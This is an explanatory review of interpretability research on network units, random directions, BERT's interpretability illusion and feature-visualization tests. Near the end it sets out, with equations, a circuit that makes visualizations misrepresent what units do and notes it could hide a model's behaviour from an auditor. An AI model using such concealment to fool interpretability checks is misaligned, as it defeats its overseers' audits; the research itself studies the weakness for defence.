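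It also matters whether a study counts all detectors or only unique ones. In the layer with dogs, flowers and cars, unit 1 picks out dogs and unit 2 picks out flowers, so there are two unique detectors. Suppose the axes are rotated so that the new units are the directions (0.87, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.87). On the first, the dogs score 0.87, the flowers 0.5 and the cars about −0.96. On the second, the dogs score 0.5, the flowers −0.87 and the cars about 0.26. Both new units have only dogs in their top ten, so both rows look perfect, but the layer now has only one unique detector. Random directions could therefore look as good as units one at a time while covering fewer concepts between them. Bau and colleagues' count doesn't show how much of the 80 per cent drop comes from repeated concepts and how much from directions that match nothing.

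A person can caption a row of images with any phrase that fits, including "postures" or "spread shapes", while Network Dissection can give each unit only one label, taken from Broden's vocabulary. A direction whose top images are all dogs with brown heads could match "dog" at best, and one that picks out postures would probably match nothing. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a clear meaning outside that vocabulary will score badly.

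Broden's limited vocabulary affects both units and random directions, but perhaps not equally. Its words are common names for things, and units might line up with nameable things while random directions pick out patterns that are just as consistent but have no short name. If so, the 80 per cent figure would overstate the difference in coherence. It would still be a fair measure of how often a direction matches a concept that people have a word for, which is much of what researchers want from an interpretation. A fixed vocabulary also removes the flexibility that makes captions unreliable, because nobody can invent an either-or label after seeing the images.

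Neither study asked people to judge units and random directions without knowing which was which. The crowd raters saw only real units, and Szegedy and colleagues saw both but knew which they were looking at. A blinded comparison of image rows from units, random directions and random selection would have addressed how much of the apparent pattern came from the viewer and how much from the unit.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) takes a position between the two results. It reports, from experience with an image network called GoogLeNet, that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. It shows top-activating examples and optimized images for several random directions, which it says were hand-picked for being interpretable. It gives no rates, so this view is an informed impression. The view fits the rotation test, in which a minority of the detectors survived, and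 Szegedy and colleagues' rows, especially if those were hand-picked too.

The same researchers found that some mixtures of units are meaningful, and not by accident. When they added a unit that responds to black and white to one that responds to mosaics, the optimized image was a black and white mosaic. They also found polysemantic units, which they took as a sign that a unit isn't always the right thing to look at. But they said they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether any directions are particularly meaningful.

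### Choosing directions instead of drawing them at random

Later researchers derived directions from the activations themselves. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues recorded the activations of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, for a million photographs and analyzed them with standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, and these don't need to be at right angles. The researchers then generated images for points along each direction and described what changed from one end to the other.

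They first tried the methods on an artificial layer where they knew the right answer. Its 28 filters detected striped edges and differed only in the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and which side of an edge was dark. ICA recovered all three properties, PCA missed the angle, and two other methods recovered none. This check is useful because it shows that the method and the viewers can find a pattern that is there.

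For the first two real layers, Dey and colleagues listed seven properties they expected to find, based on earlier work on individual units. With 16 ICA directions they found all seven in both layers, and with PCA they found five in the first layer and six in the second. They warn of confirmation bias, since people are more likely to notice a change they already expect. This is a serious concern here because the viewers had seven things to look for, 16 chances to find each one, and no random directions for comparison. Dey and colleagues also expected the higher layers to be harder, since nobody has a clear list of what should be there.

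*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) groups a unit's 100 top-activating images by the distance between their activations, with the aim of splitting polysemantic units into separate directions, or concept vectors. The images' activations were much more similar to these vectors than to the unit's own axis. This is expected if the vectors are fitted to groups of nearby activations, and it doesn't by itself show that people find the vectors easier to interpret.

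Klindt and colleagues made a broader comparison. They used K-means, which sorts activations into a chosen number of clusters, and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. In the layer with dogs, flowers and cars, K-means would find all three centres, including the one for cars, which neither unit picks out. The researchers applied K-means to an early layer of 256 units in a network called ResNet50, and compared the results with the units and with directions from PCA, ICA and other methods.

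The researchers scored directions automatically instead of asking people to rate thousands of them. The score is the average visual similarity among the five images with the highest values on a direction, as measured by a separate network. The K-means directions scored higher than the units and all the alternatives, including a sparse autoencoder. The researchers also show rows of images for K-means directions and units, chosen at five fixed points in the range of scores to avoid picking the best ones, and the K-means rows look more coherent.

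The score has some support from human judgements. Klindt and colleagues used data from a forced-choice test in which people saw images that strongly and weakly activate a unit, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. The similarity measure agreed with people's choices moderately well in the early layers, reaching 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the researchers concentrated on an early layer. But participants judged only individual units, not the K-means directions, so the claim that these directions are more interpretable to people rests on the automatic score and the researchers' own impression of the rows.

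The comparison is also partly circular. K-means groups images that lie close together in activation space, and images that lie close together in an early layer tend to look alike. A score based on how alike images look is therefore almost bound to favour K-means directions. Consistent with this, their advantage over units was largest when the researchers measured similarity by average colour alone and smaller when they measured it by object category. They also found a gap between K-means directions and units in untrained networks, so at least part of the advantage comes from the images and the architecture.

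In another experiment, they added the activations of every pair of units in a layer and compared the sum's score with that of the better unit in the pair. Most sums scored lower, but a good fraction scored higher. Units that already had a high score gained the least from any partner. An arbitrary mixture therefore usually scores lower than a good unit, as the rotation test also suggests.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) did ask people to judge directions other than units, on a much larger scale. The directions were dictionary features from six vision transformers, a more recent type of image network. Participants predicted where in a new image a feature would activate and described what it represents. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed quality checks. Scores are measured from chance level.

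Four of the networks were foundation models, large general-purpose networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, and the other two were trained on labelled images. The foundation models' features were consistently harder to interpret than those of the labelled-image networks of the same size. A network's performance on other tasks didn't predict how interpretable its features were, whichever benchmark the researchers used. This agrees with the rotation test, where the number of detectors varied widely while accuracy stayed the same. But when Bau and colleagues compared different networks, those with more object detectors tended to do better at recognizing human actions.

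People best understood the features that activate in only a small area of the image. This may reflect how people read pictures in general, since a highlighted patch on a dog's ear has far fewer possible interpretations than a highlight spread across the whole scene. The test probably also contributes, because it is easier to predict where a feature will activate when it activates in one place.

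## Annotators reading the sentences that most activate BERT

Szegedy and colleagues compared units with random directions but did not show anyone randomly chosen images. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues used both random directions and randomly chosen sentences as controls. They began with one neuron in the language model BERT that looked easy to interpret.

### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers ran 164,246 questions from Quora through BERT and sorted them by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears ranked near the top. The neuron seemed to respond to song titles, or perhaps to one way of phrasing a question.

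They then sorted 58,645 Wikipedia sentences by how strongly each activated the same neuron. This time, the sentences near the top opened with a date. One was about Everton football club entering talks about a stadium in June 2006, another about an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940, and a third about the manager of the band Queen announcing a new contract in August 2010. A viewer who already believed the neuron responded to songs might count the Queen sentence as support.

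Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the ones that most activated the neuron described characters pulling a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. The model was the same for every dataset, and each list of top sentences suggests a clear meaning on its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and say that many other neurons behave the same way.

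### Ten sentences at a time

The study measured how common the illusion is using four corpora: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia sentences, the novels and a second, larger sample of Wikipedia. BERT adds a marker to the start of every input, and researchers often treat the final-layer vector at that marker as a summary of the whole sentence. The vector has 768 coordinates, and the study calls each one a "neuron".

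Annotators read sentences in sets of ten, with each set taken from one corpus. A set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that most activated a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set, recording whether it contained a pattern and which sentences showed it. A pattern had to cover at least three sentences. The annotators, who seem to have been the researchers themselves, knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

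| Sets of ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.80 |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.05 |

The annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, and far less often in random sentences. The patterns in top-activating sets also covered more of the sentences. The last column includes only sets in which someone found a pattern, so no entry could be below three, and even in sets of random sentences a pattern covered about half of them.

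### How often one annotator saw a pattern in random sentences

Both annotators saw a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, which is the 14 per cent in the table. In another 11 sets only one of them did, so at least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 sets, or 52 per cent. Across both annotators, 19 of the 58 answers reported a pattern. This gives an average false-positive rate of 33 per cent for a single annotator, which is the relevant figure for a researcher who inspects a unit alone.

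The same calculation gives 84 per cent for neurons (42 of 50 answers) and 91 per cent for random directions (60 of 66). The gap between real and random material is still wide, but a single annotator's "yes" is weaker evidence than it appears from comparing 80 with 14 per cent.

The annotators also agreed on random sets only slightly more often than two people guessing independently would. If each guesser says yes with probability $p = 19/58$, then on average both say yes on $29p^2$ sets, they split on $29 \times 2p(1-p)$, and both say no on $29(1-p)^2$.

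| Random sets | Both yes | Split | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Expected from independent guessers | 3.1 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

This slight excess of agreement comes from one corpus, Quora, where neither annotator saw a pattern in any of the five random sets. In the other 24 sets, both annotators saw a pattern in 4, only one did in 11, and neither did in 9. If they had guessed independently at their average rate of yes answers in those sets, the expected counts would be 3.8, 11.5 and 8.8.

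Both annotators would have noticed an obvious shared topic in a random set, so their split answers suggest that many of the patterns depended on who was looking. This conclusion is tentative because there were only 29 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues take the 14 per cent as a sign that their corpora have topic biases, and some of the patterns may well be real.

A pattern that needs only three sentences out of ten is easy to find by chance. Suppose an annotator checks ten random sentences for five unrelated properties, each present in 10 per cent of the corpus's sentences. Each property has about a 7 per cent chance of appearing in at least three of the ten, so the chance that at least one property does is about 30 per cent. With ten properties, it is about 52 per cent. The annotators could look for many more than ten, since the patterns they recorded include flirtation, Windows 8, Indian paperwork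 and very long sentences. Two people who try different properties will also tend to find patterns in different sets of sentences.

The table counts a set as agreed if both annotators found at least one pattern in it, even if one found "music" and the other "quoted phrases".

### Neurons and random directions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals. Wilson's method, applied to the study's counts, gives 95 per cent intervals of 61 to 91 per cent for neurons, 66 to 91 per cent for random directions, and 6 to 31 per cent for random sentences. The difference between top-activating and random sentences is therefore well supported, but the similar results for neurons and random directions don't establish that the two are equal, because the same counts could easily arise if neurons were 20 percentage points better or worse.

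Still, a tie would be unsurprising in this part of BERT. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that someone could rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the output, so nothing distinguishes its axes from other directions. The neurons inside the feedforward layers are different, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

The coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons belong to the residual stream. Bau and colleagues, who found 80 per cent fewer detectors after rotation, studied a layer with a ReLU on each unit. Both results can therefore be right, and the BERT result provides little evidence about feedforward neurons.

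### Why the pattern depends on the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after grouping descriptions that meant the same thing. It's unclear how much data this average is based on. The table covers 25 sets for 25 neurons, or one corpus per neuron, and a single set can't show whether a neuron's meaning changes between corpora. The 25 may be pairs of a neuron and a corpus, or the average may include annotations that the table leaves out. The paper's totals for individual annotators add up to 204 annotations, 30 more than two annotators would need for 87 sets.

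The average also has no control, which matters since annotators would describe ten random Quora questions differently from ten random sentences from novels. The case for the illusion therefore depends more on individual neurons such as 221, and on the researchers' three explanations of the illusion: idiosyncratic datasets, local semantic coherence and annotator error.

The corpora differ so much that a linear classifier could identify which one a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the sentence's vector. Each corpus therefore has a different kind of sentence farthest along a given direction in the vector space.

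Pooling the corpora might not reveal this. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations for every neuron and every pair of corpora, and found that they overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, all ten sentences from one corpus scored higher than all ten from the other, so the top ten of the combined corpora would include none of the lower-scoring sentences.

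Neuron 221 could also be polysemantic. As a made-up example, suppose its activation is 9 for questions about songs, 7 for sentences that open with a date, 5 for sentences about people taking things out of pockets, and close to 0 for everything else. If each corpus contained only one of these kinds of sentence, the three lists would look just as they did. All three descriptions would be correct but incomplete, because the viewer saw too little data. The random-direction control can't rule this out, because a random mixture of coordinates may also respond to several things. A researcher could test it by checking whether all three kinds of sentence score well above the average for the pooled corpora.

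### Neighbourhoods in the activation space

Separate regions explain why the pattern changes between corpora, but not why ten sentences from one corpus should have anything in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to local semantic coherence, BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. They distinguish three ways in which the space could represent a concept such as mathematics:

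- A global concept has a direction. From any starting point, moving that way leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics sit together in a cluster, and an arrow that happens to point at the cluster will bring them up.

If local concepts produce the patterns, the top ten sentences for a direction should resemble one another about as closely as each resembles its nearest neighbours. To check this, the researchers found the ten nearest neighbours of each top sentence in the full space. They made one histogram of the similarities (dot products) between the top sentences and these neighbours, and another of the similarities among the top sentences themselves. If bar $i$ has height $a_i$ in the first histogram and $b_i$ in the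 second, the locality score is the histograms' overlap divided by their union:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

If one histogram had bars of height 0, 2 and 8 and the other had bars of height 1, 6 and 3, the score would be (0 + 2 + 3)/(1 + 6 + 8), or one third.

Directions that annotators had called meaningful averaged 0.026, and those they had called meaningless averaged 0.010 (p = 0.0004). Directions called meaningful averaged higher in each corpus, but the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level in either of the two drawn from Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from local geometry.

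The scores support the weaker claim that lists with a pattern look more like a single neighbourhood than lists without one. They don't measure how much of a pattern comes from the neighbourhood, and the average scores for both kinds of list are close to zero. A high score also doesn't show whether a concept is local or global, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that a global concept can't be the source of the pattern when a direction's meaning changes from corpus to corpus.

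A few odd sentences also appear in the top tens of many neurons. In the Quora corpus, the 1 per cent of sentences farthest from the rest fill 48 per cent of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is among the top sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons. This repetition can make a theme such as songs or nested quotation marks appear to belong to many neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1 per cent of sentences, and then 10 per cent. The repetition may also have weakened the blinding, since an annotator who recognized a sentence from an earlier set could guess that the new set wasn't random.

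BERT has some directions with a meaning that holds in all four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences by a neuron's activation, cut the ranking into five equal parts and counted a given word in each part. A pair of a neuron and a word passed their test if the counts rose at every step or fell at every step, which would happen in 2 of 120 orders, or 1.7 per cent of the time, if the order were random. For 915 common words, between 23 and 30 per cent of pairs passed in any one corpus. In all four corpora, 1.9 per cent passed, compared with far less than one in a million if the orders were random and independent across corpora.

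The words that passed most often were a quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are". Few people would name any of these as the pattern after reading ten sentences about songs. The researchers don't give the same count for random directions, so these results show that the space has consistent directions, but not that the neurons are special among them.

The ten sentences that most activate a direction can also hide a global concept. If a direction mixes ten global concepts, its top ten might include one sentence for each, and a viewer would see no pattern. So the three neurons in which neither annotator found a pattern are not necessarily meaningless.

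### How much came from the annotators

The third explanation, annotator error, is based partly on how much the six annotators differed. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, often reporting several in the same set. Some of this difference may have arisen because the annotators didn't all judge the same sets, and someone who got more random sentences would find fewer patterns.

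Annotators reported patterns in random sentences 33 per cent of the time and in top-activating sentences 84 to 91 per cent of the time, so apophenia does not fully explain the patterns they found. Most of the patterns in top-activating sets therefore came from the corpus and from the way BERT arranges sentences, though correcting the ratings for false positives would lower the share of neurons that count as meaningful.

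The viewer of neuron 221 correctly saw that the Quora questions were about songs, but was wrong to conclude from them that the neuron detects songs. More annotators would not have caught the error, because they would all have been reading the same questions. Checking a second corpus exposed it immediately, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, such a test can reject a description that fits only one corpus, but whether the model uses the direction is a separate causal question.

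### Evidence from later language models

The study covers one model and almost entirely one layer, though the researchers looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too. Summarizing a sentence in one vector also gives annotators more freedom than activations for single words would, since nothing indicates which part of the sentence mattered. Elhage and colleagues highlighted the words on which a neuron fired and asked raters for one rule that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. By that standard, only about 35 per cent of the feedforward neurons in their ordinary language models were interpretable. The average BERT pattern, which covered 6.8 sentences out of ten, would not have met it. But Elhage and colleagues included no random text, so their raters' false-positive rate is unknown.

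A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, repeated the comparison of neurons and random directions in a small model, Pythia-70M, using language models instead of annotators. GPT-4 described a direction from five passages that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict activations on other passages. In the residual stream, the coordinate axes beat random directions "quite strongly". This differs from the near-tie in BERT and from what one would expect given the rotation argument.

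The result depends on what the score measures. Some axes stayed highly active through whole passages, such as those made up mostly of numbers. A description like "numeric values" scored well because it separated those passages from random ones, but it explained none of the variation from word to word within a passage. So the axes in this model did capture something at the level of passages that random directions missed.

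Mixed corpora offer some protection against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that help predict one specific next word, using the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. For each neuron, the prompts that activated it most came from at least two of these datasets, so a consistent pattern is less likely to reflect the quirks of a single dataset. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text.

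*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of the corpus effect. It scored dictionary features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B on four corpora: the Pile, C4 (web text), Wikipedia and computer code. A language model wrote the descriptions of the features and scored them in four ways. The researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score in every corpus. It ranged from 0.018 to 0.414, depending on the model and the scoring method, and the researchers call anything below 0.5 poor.

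The average score over all features barely changed between corpora. On Pythia-160M, for example, the mean of one score was between 0.655 and 0.688 in every corpus, so averages alone don't show the instability. Some of the instability may be legitimate, since a feature for code should score differently on Wikipedia. But that can't easily explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

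Van der Ben and colleagues' study isn't a replication of the BERT result, because no people rated the features and the descriptions stayed similar across conditions while the scores changed. For neuron 221, the apparent meaning changed. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that another random draw of examples from the same corpus could reshuffle the scores as much as a change of corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues had no comparable check. They could have split the Quora questions in half and read the top ten from each half to see how much a neuron's apparent meaning shifts when the corpus stays the same.

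## Predicting a unit's response from its visualization

In a prediction test, participants study a unit's visualizations, then look at new images and say which one activates the unit more. Running the images through the network shows whether they are right. The BERT study had no such check, because its annotators only said whether they saw a pattern in ten sentences. In a prediction test, someone who sees a dog's head in the visualization of a unit that has nothing to do with dogs will on average do no better than chance. Apophenia can therefore make participants more confident, but it shouldn't be expected to raise their scores.

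Starting in 2020, researchers applied such tests to feature visualizations. These pictures particularly needed testing because researchers had spent years making them easier to recognize, which doesn't necessarily make them more informative.

### How the constraints shape the picture

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general problem as a search for the image

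$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation, $R(x)$ is a penalty that is large for unnatural images, and $\lambda$ is a weight the researcher chooses. Nobody has a formula for what makes an image natural, so researchers use substitutes, such as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels.

A made-up unit that looks at a row of only four pixels shows what this penalty does. Black is 0 and white is 1.

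| Row of pixels | Activation | Penalty | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes (0, 1, 0, 1) | 5 | 3 | **5** | 3.5 | −1 |
| Sharp edge (0, 0, 1, 1) | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | **4** | 2.5 |
| Gradual change (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) | 3.5 | ⅓ | 3.5 | 3.33 | **2.83** |

The unit is the same in every column, but the highest-scoring picture is a set of stripes, an edge or a smooth gradient, depending on $\lambda$. Only the column without a penalty shows what activates the unit most.

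Fel and colleagues point out that such penalties also suppress real fine detail, including edges. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback. Some researchers have therefore used a filter that smooths flat areas but preserves edges, and others have smoothed the gradient instead of the image. Smoothing the gradient stops the optimizer from amplifying fine patterns unless the gradient keeps reinforcing them.

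Olah and colleagues' 2017 method belongs to this last family. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shifts between light and dark (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies). The method adjusts these waves rather than the pixels, and boosts the broad ones. It also averages the activation over many randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of the image, so a pattern that activates the unit strongly only at one exact position gets a low score.

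This worked for the networks of the time. According to Fel and colleagues, an older network called VGG needed at least a dozen kinds of random change to produce readable pictures, and no number of them was enough for recent, deeper networks. When they used the method on a vision transformer, the pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do, and people couldn't interpret them.

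Each wave in the image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Their own method, MACO, sets every magnitude to its average over a large collection of photographs and optimizes only the phases. This choice is based on psychological experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes removes the need for $\lambda$, and two kinds of random change (cropping and added noise) are enough.

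MACO uses no second trained network, so a viewer can't mistake that network's knowledge for the unit's. But even if all the phases were random, the method would give the image a photograph's balance of coarse and fine detail, making it look more like clouds than static. Fel and colleagues also chose the constraint because of how people recognize things. When a MACO picture is easy to read, that is partly because of the method's design, so a viewer can't take its legibility alone as evidence about the unit.

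Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) report in the appendix of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that images made with Olah and colleagues' method activated their units about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimization at the activation level that photographs reach, the images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. The recognizable shapes therefore appeared only at activations far beyond those the network normally produces.

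### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues then tested whether the finished pictures are useful, using units from Inception V1 (GoogLeNet). In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one unit at the sides of the screen, nine that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. In the centre were two new photographs, one that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it weakly. The participant picked the one they thought activated the unit strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

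In the first experiment, ten people who knew about image networks judged 45 units. They saw synthetic reference images in some blocks, natural photographs in others, and no reference images in the rest. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number of reference images.

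| Reference images | Participants | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strong | 23 | 64% | 73% |

These accuracy figures give a rough estimate of how often participants know the answer, if we assume that they guess the rest of the time. If they know it on a share $k$ of trials, their accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$, so $k$ is twice the accuracy minus 1. That makes $k$ 64 per cent for the synthetic images in the first experiment and 84 per cent for the photographs. It is only 28 per cent for a single synthetic image, the way many publications present a unit. The estimates are rough because real participants also have hunches between knowing and guessing.

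The score for photographs was almost the same in both experiments, but the score for synthetic images fell by ten points in the second. Including lay people doesn't seem to have caused the drop. Thirteen of that experiment's 23 participants had no background in image networks, and they did about as well as the ten experts (p = 0.44). A modest difference could go undetected in groups this small, but the result doesn't support the idea that reading these images is a skill specialists acquire.

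Borowski and colleagues also checked whether the units shown in publications are unusually easy to predict. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were hand-picked for being interpretable, mostly from Olah and colleagues' list. Participants did slightly better on these nine, but the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the two types of image (p = 0.035).

Participants' impressions of the images didn't match how well they used them. They were highly confident more often with photographs than with synthetic images, and about 3.7 seconds faster on trials they got right. In a separate task, they saw synthetic images beside the photographs that most activate the same unit, and rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation, from −100 to +100. The three units came from the hand-picked list, so the ratings should have been favourable, but they varied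 very widely between people and averaged close to neutral. After the main task, the ratings improved significantly for only one of the three units.

People scored well above chance with pictures that they didn't, on average, find intuitive. A few described the synthetic images as exhausting to understand, and four said that their first gut feeling was more reliable. The researchers say they were often surprised that participants had found the right image. Ratings of how meaningful a picture looks don't measure what people can do with it, so a study that collects only ratings could miss information that viewers use.

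A correct choice doesn't show that the participant understood the unit, because the test was deliberately easy. The weakly activating photograph always came from the 20 that activated the unit least out of 50,000, and the strongly activating one ranked around the hundredth highest. If a unit responds to floppy ears and a participant decides from the pictures that it responds to animals, the participant will still choose correctly between a spaniel and a bridge. The wrong description would fail only if the bridge were replaced by an animal without floppy ears, such as a horse. Several participants said they sometimes just identified the weakly activating photograph and chose the other one. Borowski and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how much the visualizations help.

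Photographs may have had an advantage because the reference photographs and the correct answer came from the same extreme end of the same collection, so they could share backgrounds or colours that have no effect on the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should concern how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs in the test, but it doesn't show that participants had identified what activated the unit. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, photographs of whole dogs will help a participant choose the right photograph without showing which part of the dog matters.

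### Choosing between two occlusions

Several reviewers and listeners raised such doubts, so the same group designed a second test. Olah and colleagues had argued that optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. If so, synthetic images should help people predict how a unit's response changes when part of a photograph disappears.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a square of uniform colour with sides 40 per cent as long as the photograph's. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so chance was again 50 per cent. Because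 both copies came from the same photograph, participants couldn't rely on a general resemblance to the reference images.

The researchers recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and kept only those who passed five checks of attention and effort. The five groups had 50 people each. Every person answered 18 main questions without feedback, one for each of 18 units of Inception V1.

| Nine reference images | Accuracy |
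|---|---|
| None (control) | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

All four displays beat the control, and none beat the others. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so low effort among the workers doesn't explain the low scores. Each figure is uncertain by 3 to 5 points, so the study could have missed a small advantage for synthetic images, but it didn't find the clear advantage that the causal argument predicts.

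People scored 60 per cent without seeing anything about the unit, because some parts of a photograph matter to most units. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object would score 63 per cent, as would always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform patch. A participant who followed either rule without knowing what the unit does would therefore appear to understand it somewhat. The synthetic images added 7 points to the control score, bringing it to 67 per cent, which is 17 points above chance.

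Participants' choices also agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, no comparison exceeded 0.40. People who saw synthetic images were relatively inconsistent with one another. The researchers suggest that people draw similar conclusions from photographs because photographs are more familiar. Accuracy varied more by unit than by display. A few units were easy with any display, while participants scored clearly below chance on one other. Participants did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

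The size of the squares limits what the test can detect. One square may cover an eye, an ear and part of the background at once, so knowing exactly which of them mattered might not help a participant. Neither study tested random directions, so the scores show how much people learn about units from the pictures, but not whether they would predict a unit's behaviour better than that of an arbitrary mixture of units.

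Fel and colleagues also used the occlusion task, with MACO pictures and a control group that saw no visualizations. They needed such a test because their automatic scores don't measure how well people can predict a unit's response. One score, plausibility, measures how far a visualization of a class, such as white sharks, is from real photographs of that class, so lower is better. They left out methods with a learned prior, arguing that these would inevitably score better because the prior forces the pictures to look like photographs. MACO's fixed magnitudes give it a weaker form of the same advantage. In the occlusion task, looking natural helps a picture only if it helps people understand the unit, and the control group shows how well people can predict without visualizations.

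### A circuit that changes only the picture

A person can also read a visualization correctly and still be wrong about what the unit responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens. They started with two units in the last layer of Inception V1, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to donuts. They then added a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a donut.

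The trick depends on a small extra network, E, which they trained to tell photographs from feature visualizations. It outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization, including the half-finished images that the optimization passes through. Two intermediate units, B and C, combine this output with D and F:

$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of D or F. Suppose it is 100. For a photograph of feathers, with D at 1, F at 8 and E at 1, B is max(0, −99) = 0 and C is max(0, 8) = 8, so A is 8, the same as F. For a synthetic image with D at 5, F at 2 and E at 0, B is 5 and C is max(0, −98) = 0, so A is 5, the same as D. Small changes to the pixels can therefore raise A only by raising D, so the optimization produces an image of a donut.

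The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit's visualization showed something other than what the unit responds to. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They also made the visualization show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a new unit whose weights held a copy of the painting. They chose the number of optimization steps for the published pictures by judging which looked best, and they note that there is no principled way to choose it.

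They also found a method that needs no extra classifier. It uses the gap that Borowski and colleagues measured between activations for synthetic images and for photographs. The method adds a component that stays at zero for all ordinary photographs and switches on only at the much higher activations that the optimization reaches. In one layer of the ResNet-50 network, this made the visualizations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

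Geirhos and colleagues offer the circuit mainly as proof that a visualization can be independent of what a unit does with photographs. They don't claim that ordinary networks contain such circuits, though they mention that a company could use one to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor. Asking viewers whether the donut looks meaningful would never expose the circuit, but a two-image test with photographs probably would, because participants who expected donuts would fail to pick out the feathers.

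### Different paths through an ordinary network

The fooling circuit sends photographs and synthetic images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues checked whether something similar happens in an unaltered network. They used units in the last layer of Inception V1 because each stands for a known class, such as a breed of dog. If a visualization of a class explains how the network handles photographs of that class, the visualization and the photographs should activate similar units in the layers before the last.

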